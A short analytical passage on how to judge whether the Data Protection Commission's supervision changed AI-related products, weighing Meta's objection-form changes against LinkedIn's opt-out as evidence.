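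Regulators have an interest in saying that their supervision changes products. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) presents its supervision as a way to influence products before their launch. Changes that users can see, such as Meta's simpler objection form and longer notice period, are better evidence than the accounts of regulators or companies. LinkedIn's opt-out is weaker evidence of the law's effect, because LinkedIn also offered one to its American members.
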